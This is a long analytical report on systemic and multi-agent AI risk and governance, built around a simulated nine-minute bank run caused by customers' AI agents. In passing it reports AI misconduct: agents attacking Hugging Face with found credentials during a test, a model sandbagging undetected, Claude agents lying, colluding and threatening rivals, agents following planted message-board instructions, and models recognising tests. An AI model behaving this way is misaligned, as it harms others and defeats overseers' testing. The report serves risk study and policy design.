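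None of these harms of scale is close to a catastrophe. Stack Overflow and curl could protect themselves by refusing some of what people sent them. This gave honest outsiders less reason to report real discoveries, but the damage stayed mostly within each institution. An institution that cannot refuse, such as an emergency telephone line or a laboratory that identifies new diseases, would be in a much worse position. Overload would probably cause a catastrophe only if several such institutions failed during the same crisis. It is more likely to make another danger worse, for example if curl's maintainers miss a serious flaw among hundreds of false reports and an attacker finds it.

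### When nobody is responsible

In all of these cases, somebody noticed the problem and had the authority to act. Critch and Russell (*TASRA*, 2023) consider what might happen if nobody did. They classify society-wide risks from AI by who is accountable. Their first category, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm from automated processes for which no one in particular is mainly responsible. Their real-life example is the Flash Crash.

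One of their invented stories does not require advanced AI. A free program predicts whether a person is likely to be arrested, and employers use it to screen applicants. People who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and some of them begin to steal. The police use the same program, so they investigate the unemployed more often and arrest more of them, and those arrests then count as evidence that the program was right. Each employer was only avoiding applicants who looked like a bad risk. But the story is about a minority, and most people in it are no worse off.

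In Critch and Russell's larger story, the "Production Web", everyone eventually suffers. Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, and for years nearly everyone benefits. The most automated companies work fastest and prefer to deal with one another, so companies that keep people in charge lose business. In the end, automated mining, building, freight and manufacturing companies supply one another without needing people as workers or customers. They no longer have a commercial reason to protect human life, and they use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

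The story depends on four premises. The first, that AI spreads while it is useful, is almost certainly true. The second is that competition forces companies to hand over control. Some such pressure clearly exists, but competition also hurts a company whose agents make expensive mistakes. The third is that people will not agree in time on when to slow down. Critch and Russell point to the oil and tobacco industries, which resisted regulation for decades. But tobacco is also a partial counterexample, because many governments eventually restricted it and smoking fell.

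The fourth premise, that a self-sufficient group of companies would become harmful and unstoppable, is the most speculative. The machines would have to do everything, including repairing one another and supplying their own power. The companies would also have to escape their owners and the courts, which can seize a company's property whether or not it has human workers. Critch and Russell reply that people would depend on the companies for food and other necessities before they were sure of the danger. The argument therefore depends on whether people would come to rely on the companies faster than they came to understand the danger, which a story cannot establish.

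### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a closed group of companies. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and shop, but more because these institutions need people, which is less visible. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and companies need workers and customers. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey. If AI could do all this work, institutions could neglect people and still function.

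They divide the argument into six claims, which differ a good deal in how much evidence supports them.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people fairly well, but not automatically | Markets have also supported human trafficking, and states have committed genocide | Few people dispute it |
| They do so partly because they need people | Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and governments that live on oil money tend to depend less on their citizens | Pensioners have considerable political power without working |
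| If AI does the work, people lose influence | A strike has little force if machines can replace the strikers | Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so strong institutions may survive |
| AI pursues harmful incentives more effectively | Recommendation algorithms already make online content more addictive | Regulators can use AI too |
| Loss of influence in one area spreads to others | Tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and attitudes | Governments and voters can also push back against companies |
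| The loss could become permanent and even fatal | Nothing direct, because every past society has needed people | AI would have to replace people in nearly everything |

The fifth claim is the most original part of the argument. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and a government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on the government's goodwill for their income, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economic problem has become a political one.

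*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) leaves out most of this and reduces the scenario to a single chain, in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford to survive. That version is easier to answer, because an income from the government would break the chain.

People could lose influence while becoming richer. Suppose people direct 90% of an economy's spending and AI systems direct 10%. If people's spending grows by 2% a year and AI systems' spending grows by 10%, then after 30 years people spend 81% more but direct only 48% of the total. After 50 years their share is 17%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

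The argument is hard to test. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified projection, wages rise for a while before they collapse, so a healthy labour market doesn't show whether their theory is right. They suggest some better indicators, including the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision, neither of which appears in ordinary economic statistics.

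### Accumulating damage

A disempowered society might look stable for decades. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different outcome, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Kasirzadeh calls this the "accumulative" hypothesis and contrasts it with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a catastrophe comes suddenly, usually from a superintelligent AI.

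Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals can break into millions of household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news begin to riot, and governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

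The most important premise is that damage accumulates faster than people repair it. To see why, give society 100 points of capacity to absorb shocks, let AI-related disruptions remove 10 points a year, and let people repair a fraction r of the total damage each year. The damage eventually settles at

10 / r

If people repair half of the damage each year, the damage settles at 20 points, which society can live with indefinitely. If they repair only a tenth, it reaches 100 points, which leaves nothing. The same disruptions can therefore be tolerable or ruinous, depending on the repair rate r. Kasirzadeh's scenario is most plausible if the disruptions also reduce r, as they would if distrust made it harder for governments to act.

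Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic also supports the objection, because most societies kept working and then recovered even though the virus spread around the world in months.

She also answers the objection that such a complicated process is impossible to predict. She argues that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to monitor for warning signs. That is fair, but without a measured threshold it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

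Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, leaves out resistance. In their accounts, he argues, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people who lose jobs or influence may organise, strike, vote differently or refuse to use AI. This is a strong point against any projection of steady decline. He overstates it a little, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might notice the problem and still fail to coordinate.

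Resistance would not necessarily make the future safer, either. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the best-developed case against all of this. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. A new method first has to become a useful product, then people have to adopt it, and then organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around it.

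Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI most slowly where mistakes would do the most harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software to make important predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Where organisations move faster, failures can make them more cautious. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

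Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow diffusion gives institutions time to adapt. Markets got new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash, for instance. They also expect people to keep finding work, increasingly in specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. They still expect serious harm to equality, trust and democracy, and they regard this harm as more important than speculative catastrophes, but they think it is "unlikely to be existential". Their analysis excludes military AI.

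The adoption figures for 2026 support much of this. Executives in the large international survey used AI for less than 4% of a 40-hour week on average, and hardly any of the British financial firms surveyed had given an agent broad autonomy, as one would expect if organisations were cautious about important decisions. There is little sign in these figures of the transfer of control that Critch and Russell describe.

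Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where an organisation controls how a model's output is used in decisions. The figures are less reassuring about individuals, who can use AI without a committee's approval. ChatGPT's weekly audience more than doubled between April 2025 and December 2026, and asking it for personal advice, which is a consequential use, spread quickly.

Slow diffusion may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The LessWrong essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It argues that a technology that eventually did all human work would be a new kind of thing however long it took. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that AI will eventually do all human work, since they expect people to move to new tasks as AI takes over old ones. Nobody can yet settle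 this disagreement with data, because it concerns what AI will be able to do and what people will want from one another.

Even with time, society may not adapt. Climate change has been slow and scientists have measured it carefully, yet governments have struggled to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say regulators were slow to act on social media, partly because researchers could not agree on how much harm it had caused. Kolt adds that AI companies have little reason to prevent harm that spreads thinly across society, because they do not pay for it.

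### The danger from a single model

Many researchers would say that these routes distract from a greater danger, a single very capable model that pursues the wrong goal or serves the wrong person. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have defended versions of it. Its main advantage is that it explains why several safeguards might fail together. In the accumulative scenario, a cyberattack, a market crash and a war have to coincide and make one another worse. Unlike a series of accidents, a hostile and capable system could look for each weakness in turn, adapt when people responded, and try to prevent recovery.

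That makes the single-model route more convincing for extinction in particular, provided such a system can exist and people would lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero. In their view, a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to be dangerous would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

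The events of 2026 weaken that reassurance. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which shows that a model can do damage before anyone has decided to trust it with anything important. GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to, so good behaviour on small tasks is weaker evidence than it would be for a simpler machine. Neither finding shows that a model could take over the world or would try to.

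The danger from one model also depends on how widely people have deployed it. A misaligned model that ran only in its developer's data centre would have to get out and then gain access to banks, hospitals and power companies. If those organisations already used it every day, it would have much of that access from the start, and switching it off would interrupt their work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this point. They write that an agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause catastrophic data loss, and they consider that concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident itself.

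## Why does no developer test for combined effects, and who could?

A bank might want to know how its customers' AI agents would react to a rumour. System cards would not help it much, because they mostly report how one model behaves in one situation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces a safety evaluation to the question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" In the nine-minute bank run example, the answer would be yes for all 3,000 agents.

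### What developers tested in 2026

In August 2026, Anderson wrote that system cards contained almost no tests of several agents together. The two exceptions he named were some basic capability tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 and Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses.

Claude models competing in the arena often lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training the models to run businesses and resist hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. So a developer can act on the results of a group test, at least when changing the individual model is enough to fix the problem.

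Anderson's list was out of date eight days later, when OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra with a section on unintended communication between agents. In one test, an agent had to complete a browsing task without internet access but could reach a simulated message board. Messages there encouraged it to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with the board in 27% and never followed the instructions.

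OpenAI also examined the models' reasoning on difficult ExploitGym tasks, like those that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Sol speculated about other agents and about contacting them in 43% of the sampled runs, while Astra did so in fewer than 4%.

These tests are an advance, but OpenAI filled the message board beforehand, so no other agent could reply, adapt or pass anything on. OpenAI also says it did not measure how readily its agents contact other agents working for the same user in the same Codex software, although it had seen them do so in internal testing.

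Most other assessments still examine one model at a time. When OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models in November, it decided that Astra had reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol had not, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. Independent testers often work the same way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 78 reports, one for each model release. A general lack of effort probably doesn't explain why developers don't test for combined effects, since their tests can be very extensive. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

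### Each developer sees only its own traffic

Suppose three developers supply 50%, 30% and 20% of all agents, and that agents meet at random. The chance that all k agents in a group come from the same developer is

0.5^k + 0.3^k + 0.2^k

If agents met at random, one developer would have supplied all of them in 38% of pairs and 3.4% of groups of five. In the remaining groups of five, no developer could reconstruct the whole interaction from its own records. Real meetings are not random, and a company that buys all its agents from one supplier would leave that supplier a more complete record. But the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with it on their own computers.

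Developers also seldom see the consequences. If one developer's agents made half the withdrawals in the bank run, that developer's records would show 1,500 customers receiving sensible help, but not the bank running out of cash.

The lack of records from other companies also limits one of OpenAI's better methods for predicting behaviour. To simulate coding tasks, OpenAI took recorded conversations, removed the final turn and had the new model write it, while another AI model imitated the tools' responses. The results were fairly realistic. A judge model asked to pick out the genuine record chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

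That method works because nothing before the new turn has to change. In a group of agents, if one acts differently, the others may respond differently, so the record of what they did next no longer applies. The developer would have to run the other agents too, which requires access to rivals' models and some idea of the instructions customers give those models.

Missing data can't be the whole explanation, though. Anthropic ran experiments with groups of 45 and 80 Claude agents without needing its competitors' records. When it published the experiments, it acknowledged that "we know very little" about how agents behave in complex, real-world settings with many agents.

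### Who pays for the harm

A developer that tests for combined effects pays for the test, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a test costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of expected harm. If the developer would bear 5% of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers, the test saves it only $5 million, so the developer loses money by running it. Three developers in the same position would save $15 million between them and could profitably share the cost, but each would do better if the other two paid.

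A developer may act much faster when the harm is clearly its own doing. For example, less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had new tests for agents that contact one another or attack systems outside their task. If petrol prices rise gradually because several suppliers' pricing programs respond to one another, no supplier will face similar pressure to act.

However, financial incentives don't fully determine what developers do. Anthropic published experiments in which its own models sabotaged one another and fixed prices, even though the results reflected badly on its products.

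### Too many combinations to cover

With 20 models, 50 scaffolds and 10 kinds of instructions, there are 10,000 kinds of agent, which can form about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. Testing every pair for one minute, one after another, would take 95 years.

A tester can check a random sample of pairs instead of every possible pair. If it draws 300 pairs at random from real use and none fails the test, then by the 3/n rule, the share of pairs that would fail is below 1%, with 95% confidence. The bound is the same whether there are 50 million possible pairs or 50 billion.

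Choosing a sample of agent pairs to test is difficult because nobody has a list of which agents interact in real use. A sample could also miss a rare pair that does most of the damage, and testing pairs would reveal little about a thousand agents that all react to the same event. The number of combinations makes complete coverage unrealistic, but it doesn't justify testing none of them.

### Ten acceptable releases

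Developers often judge a new model partly by comparing it with existing ones. For example, Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the company's evaluations of chemical and biological risk. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

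A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what already exists. Suppose existing models create a 1% chance of a major disaster each year, and every developer considers an increase of 0.2 percentage points acceptable. Ten releases that each add this amount would raise the chance to 3%. If developers instead accept an increase of up to 10% of the existing risk, the permitted increase grows with the total.

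| Releases | Annual risk if each adds 0.2 points | Annual risk if each adds 10% of the existing risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 6.7% |

Every developer in the example follows its own rule and can truthfully report that its model changed little. If ten companies each made one release, none would have a reason to notice that the risk had tripled.

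There is still a good case for marginal assessment. If attackers can already download a model that gives them the help they need, withholding an equally capable one protects nobody and deprives defenders of a useful tool. Adding up each model's separate risk would also exaggerate the total, because ten models that offer the same help to the same attackers may be little more dangerous than one. An accurate marginal assessment would show that the last nine add almost nothing.

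A limit on the total risk would have problems too. If society accepted at most a 2% chance of disaster, the first five releases in the example could go ahead but the sixth could not, even though it would add no more risk than any of the others. Its developer would reasonably ask why the earlier releases had used up the whole allowance.

Marginal assessment is therefore reasonable for a single decision but needs a check on the running total. Developers could compare each release with the models available on a fixed date, such as the start of the year, as well as with the latest ones. The increase at the tenth release would be two percentage points when measured from that date, compared with 0.2 when measured against the latest models.

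Even this comparison would miss some diffusion effects if it covered only capabilities. A new model might give attackers no more help than the old ones but be so cheap that half of all hospitals switch to it. Its marginal risk would appear to be zero, even though the hospitals had become much more likely to fail together.

### What a test of the whole would need

A test of combined effects would have to run the agents together and judge the result for the group. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a "single-agent evaluation gap". It arises when agents interact over many rounds and behave in ways that none of them does alone, particularly if they adapt to one another. To find such behaviour, testers would need to run the agents together for many rounds, with the tools, permissions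 and instructions they will have when deployed.

Some faults would appear almost at once. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate request but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. A second agent, which books trips, assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Each agent might pass a test of its own job. A tester who compared the ticket with what the contractor wanted would catch the mistake in a single run, and the company could prevent it by having the chatbot fill in a form with a field for the airport.

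A company that controls all its agents can already run tests like this. Reid and colleagues describe two harder cases: shared platforms, where several organisations agree on rules, and the open internet, where nobody is in charge. They also warn that companies may misjudge which case they are in. For example, a company that runs a customer-service system no longer controls every agent involved once a customer sends an agent to use it.

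For larger groups, Crawley and Tanaka propose a different method, "ecological red teaming", in which testers measure how a population's ability to carry out cyberattacks changes as they add agents. They combine it with "population pacing", which means increasing the number of agents gradually in a controlled environment and estimating the size at which the population could grow by itself. Testers would have to repeat the estimate for each new generation of models, since populations of more capable agents might reach that point with fewer members.

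In the main example, a joint attempt would succeed 10% of the time with 16 units, 14.3% with 64 and 18.3% with 256. A tester who tried all three sizes would therefore see the success rate approaching 20%, the point at which the population starts to grow.

The tests would be expensive, however. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 14.3% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 900 trials at each group size. With groups of 16 and 64, that means more than 70,000 individual runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, so a large developer could probably manage it, but few outsiders could. Testers would also have to isolate the population carefully, because the attack on Hugging Face began in a test.

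Some smaller shared environments already exist. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, agents from several companies work in one digital environment. Reid and colleagues use it to illustrate how a group can treat one agent's fabrication as fact and then resist correction. The simulated financial markets of Project Logos are closer to a test of systemic risk because researchers can use them to measure what happens to the whole market.

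### Whether the results would hold outside the test

A result from one group of agents may not apply to a group with a different mix, and the mix in real use will change as people adopt new products. Agents from different companies can also affect one another without exchanging messages. OpenAI reports that in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. A sealed test with only one company's agents could not have revealed this interaction.

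The length of a test also matters. OpenAI's agents did not find the Hugging Face credentials until two days after they began using their message board. A test that stopped after 24 hours would have shown agents discussing how to cheat, but not the attack. Slower changes are even harder to catch. Reid and colleagues note that existing tests of conformity measure how easily an agent adopts a group's false belief, but not how firmly the agent then holds that belief.

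Agents may also behave differently if they recognise that they are in a test. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of cases. If each of 16 agents had an independent 9.6% chance of recognising the test, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.096)^16 ≈ 80%

and that agent could tell the others. Copies of one model would tend to notice the same clues, so the chance would be lower than this for a group of copies. It would still be higher than for one agent, unless the copies always noticed together.

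A simulation may give a reassuring result only because it is unrealistic. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of bad ideas between agents was easy to prevent. He suggests this may be partly because the ideas that would really spread are hard to simulate. Testers could check a simulation's realism by first recreating a known incident, such as the agents' discussions before the Hugging Face attack. If the simulated agents never behaved as the real ones had, the test would deserve little trust.

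### Who could run it

Developers acting together would have the models, the computing power and the ability to switch off safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety evaluations on each other's models and published the results, which shows that rivals can give each other enough access for useful testing. But neither company tested how the two companies' models interacted. Putting Claude and GPT agents in the same simulated market would be a natural next step. The companies would still lack good information about how customers set up their agents, and a test by two developers would leave out everyone else's models.

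Government institutes are better placed to test models from many companies together, because the companies would not have to share secrets with one another. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has shown that it can find faults that arise from combinations, at least within one product. It found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to attackers. Combined with a method for hijacking the agent, the flaws allowed an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025).

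That cooperation was voluntary, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies. An institute also can't see ordinary use, so it would have to guess which agents interact and what their owners want. Even detailed records can mislead outsiders. METR (2026) found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident.

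Sector regulators have information about consequences that developers and institutes lack. A banking regulator can find out how much cash a bank holds and how quickly deposits leave, so it can define a failure precisely. But it generally doesn't have access to the models' reasoning or know which model each customer's agent uses. Because it is responsible for only one sector, it might also miss a fault in a model that banks share with hospitals.

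Platforms such as online marketplaces and code repositories can watch agents with different owners interact. A marketplace could copy its listings into a test market, add agents gradually and measure whether prices rise. It would see every offer but not the instructions behind it, so it might struggle to tell whether an agent is faulty or is following a greedy owner's instructions. Platforms that earn fees from agents' transactions may also be reluctant to publish bad results. But unlike the others, platforms can require owners to take part in a test before their agents are allowed to trade.

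A useful test of the bank run would need help from several of these groups. Developers could supply agents running on their models, and banks could describe the instructions that business customers typically give their agents. The regulator could supply realistic figures for cash and withdrawals. A state institute could then run the simulation hundreds of times, varying the mix of models and how soon each agent reacts to bad news, and count how often the bank fails.

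## What can governance do beyond the model?

Suppose a state institute simulates the nine-minute bank run, and the bank fails in a third of the simulations. A rule based on what a model can do would give nobody a reason to act on this result, because every agent served its customer well.

Goemans and colleagues describe five approaches that go beyond the model. System governance covers the products that companies build on models, and entity governance covers the companies themselves. Agent governance covers what agents may do and how they interact, and cloud governance covers the data centres where models run. Societal resilience limits the damage when the other four fail.

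The bank run example shows how they differ. Of the 3,000 agents, 300 leave for a better interest rate, another 900 leave once the bank has lost more than 2% of its deposits, and the last 1,800 leave once it has lost more than 10%.

In reality, nobody knows how many agents manage deposits, which products they belong to or what would make them withdraw the money. Without that baseline, a regulator can't tell whether the example's figure of 3,000 agents is ten times too high, or whether a new rule has made a run less likely. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is promising for inference gains, which follow measurable trends, but much harder for diffusion effects, where even a current baseline is hard to establish. They suggest that developers work with economists, social scientists and platform companies to understand these effects.

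### System governance

The company that sells a deposit agent chooses its instructions and default settings, so it knows things that the model's developer and the bank may not. Suppose one company supplies the 900 agents that leave after a loss of 2%. It could instead give its customers different triggers, spread evenly between 2% and 20%. After the first 300 agents leave, the bank's total loss L, as a percentage of deposits, settles where

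L = 3 + 9 × (L − 2)/18

because the 900 agents control 9% of deposits and a share (L − 2)/18 of them have triggers below L. The solution is 4%. Only 100 of the 900 agents leave, the loss never reaches 10%, and the other 1,800 agents stay.

One company could therefore prevent this correlated failure by changing a setting, but only because it supplies all 900 agents. If it supplied only 100 and its rivals kept the 2% trigger, the loss would reach 11% in the second wave and the run would continue. The company also has a commercial reason to keep the 2% trigger. A customer with a 20% trigger would be among the last to leave a bank that really was failing, and a rival could advertise a faster exit.

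Goemans and colleagues might not cover this company. They would focus on products that make a model much more capable and leave most others to existing laws, such as those on product liability and data protection, and a product that moves money doesn't need unusual capability. For diffusion effects, the number of people who use a product is a better reason to examine it than its capability.

### Entity governance

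Entity governance puts responsibility on an organisation's managers and on the regulator that supervises them. It includes internal reporting channels, risk committees and, in stricter forms, registration or licences. A regulator can demand records that outsiders never see. It can also ask a bank's board how long the bank would survive if all its customers' AI agents moved deposits elsewhere.

Existing liquidity rules work on a longer timescale. The international standard adopted after the 2008 financial crisis requires banks to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The bank in the example can raise $3 billion in three hours, so it could do well on a 30-day test and still fail in nine minutes. A regulator could add a one-hour test and require more cash. Cash earns less than loans, so customers would probably pay for this protection through lower interest on deposits.

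Entity governance could also reduce monoculture if regulators made firms find out how much they depend on one supplier. In the survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents relied on vendors' assurances and contracts to oversee those systems.

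Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that licences can protect established companies from competition and that risk reviews can turn into form-filling. Entity governance also works poorly when responsibility is spread across many parties. It would cover the bank and perhaps the largest developers, but not a small business that runs its own deposit agent on a downloaded model.

### Agent governance and its infrastructure

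Agent governance covers how much people delegate to agents and how agents interact. Goemans and colleagues would start with better multi-agent evaluations, then add "agent infrastructure", a term Chan and colleagues (2025) use in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* for shared technical systems outside the agents that shape how agents affect one another and the world. Chan and colleagues compare it to HTTPS, the protocol that lets a browser check that it has reached the right website. Banks, platforms and standards bodies would have to build and run most of this infrastructure.

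The table lists the parts they propose and applies each one to the bank run.

| Part | What it does | Possible use in the bank run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Gives each agent a label that leads to information about it | The bank sees that 900 withdrawals come from one product |
| Identity binding | Links an agent to a person or company | The bank confirms which customer the agent works for |
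| Certification | Lets someone vouch for an agent's properties | The bank admits only agents with tested spending limits |
| Agent channel | Separates agents' traffic from people's | The bank slows agents while people can still log in |
| Oversight layer | Lets a person or program block an action | A business's treasurer approves large transfers |
| Communication protocol | Gives agents a common way to exchange messages | The bank tells all the agents how much cash it has |
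| Commitment device | Holds agents to their promises | Agents agree to wait before withdrawing |
| Incident reporting | Collects reports of harm | A regulator notices withdrawals at several banks |
| Rollback | Reverses an action | A bank cancels transfers that are not yet final |

The commitment device deals most directly with the cause of the run. The bank has $1.5 billion in cash and can raise the other $1.5 billion within three hours. If 1,500 of the 3,000 agents promised to wait that long, the bank could pay the rest immediately and still pay everyone on time. Each agent would prefer that others wait, so the promise would have to be conditional on 1,500 agents making it. The device would help only if the bank were solvent, because agents that promised to wait at an insolvent bank would lose money.

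Financial regulators have shown more interest in identity and consent. Infobae reports that Barr wants strict authentication, proof that a customer agreed to each specific action, and technical limits on what agents can do. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes six building blocks for agentic finance, including a reliable way to know who authorised an agent and what authority it has. These measures would help stop a thief's agent from emptying an account, but all 3,000 agents in the bank run would pass such checks, since each was acting for a real customer. Identifiers help against a run only if someone also counts the withdrawals and can slow them down.

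Another proposal is to switch agents off. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for an AI kill switch in September 2026 (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Switching off every deposit agent would halt the run at once, but customers would realise that something was wrong and could still withdraw by phone. Their agents would also stop paying wages and suppliers. A switch that blocked only large withdrawals would do less damage.

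Rollbacks have limited use. A bank can recall a pending transfer, but it may not be able to recover money the customer has already spent. Customers who expect their withdrawals to be reversed might also set their agents to withdraw their money earlier next time.

### Privacy and agents that stay outside

Tracing an agent's actions requires keeping a record of them. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* points out that a payment agent's records can reveal a person's spending habits, business relationships or financial difficulties. A permanent identifier adds to the problem, because companies could use it to connect everything a person's agents do on different websites.

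An agent could instead show each website a different identifier, which only the issuer could trace to the agent's owner. The issuer would become an attractive target for hackers and governments, so it would need strict rules about when to reveal a name. A bank could detect a run without names by counting withdrawals from each product and updating the count every few seconds.

Agents can also stay outside the identification system. An agent with its owner's password can click through a bank's website much as a person would, and the bank may not notice. The owner has most to gain from this during a bank run, because if identified agents have to wait three hours, an unidentified one can withdraw its owner's money first. Banks could encourage identification by offering identified agents faster payments in ordinary times. They could also apply the same limits to every large withdrawal, whoever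 requests it.

Even willing companies may not know which system to join. The most common barrier to preparing for agents was uncertainty about technical standards or protocols, named by 39% of respondents in The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

### Cloud governance

Cloud providers know how much computing power each customer uses. They could also check customers' identities and scan some of the output of their models. Goemans and colleagues think these methods are most promising when combined.

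Suppose ten of a provider's million customers use AI to prepare cyberattacks. A program that scans content catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the innocent customers, or about 10,000. Now suppose 90% of attackers and 1% of innocent customers also show unusual surges in computing, independently of the first signal. If the provider investigates only customers with both signals, it finds about eight attackers and 100 innocent customers, which is few enough for people to check. In practice the signals would not be independent, because honest security researchers would often trigger both, so the provider would need to know which customers are researchers.

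This could help against a growing population of agents like the one Crawley and Tanaka describe, if the agents ran on rented computers. It would do almost nothing about the bank run. If each of the 3,000 agents used 5,000 tokens to read the news and order a transfer, they would use 15 million in total, fewer than Anthropic's 45 agents used to look for software flaws. Their messages would also look like ordinary banking.

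Cloud governance also has the most serious practical problems of the five approaches. Goemans and colleagues note that critics consider identity checks incompatible with some privacy rules, and they doubt that monitoring at the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Agents could also run on their owners' computers, or spread across several providers, none of which would see the whole group.

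### Societal resilience

Resilience measures can work even if nobody finds the responsible agent or company. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2025) distinguishes measures that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or remedy the damage. To avoid a bank run, businesses could divide their money among several banks, so that each business had less reason to panic about any one of them. As a defence, the bank could pledge securities to the central bank in advance, so that it could borrow the missing $1.42 billion within minutes. If the bank failed anyway, the authorities could remedy much of the harm by keeping its payments running while they sold it. All three measures would help just as much if people started the run.

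Other sectors need different measures. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders, which makes it harder to turn a model's advice into a pathogen. Hospitals that share an AI system could keep a second supplier and regularly practise working without either.

Gandhi and colleagues (2025) propose a *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* for deciding where such measures are most urgent. It uses indicators of a society's vulnerability, its capacity to cope with harm and its capacity to adapt. For bank runs, these might be the share of uninsured deposits, the cash banks can raise in an hour, and the time regulators take to change a rule. The same model could be an acceptable risk in one country and a serious one in another. A single national score would be less useful, because a country can have resilient banks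 but fragile hospitals.

The UK AI Security Institute has also begun a societal resilience programme. According to Goemans and colleagues, it studies how people use AI in practice, including whether autonomous agents could destabilise finance. This research could help supply the missing baseline.

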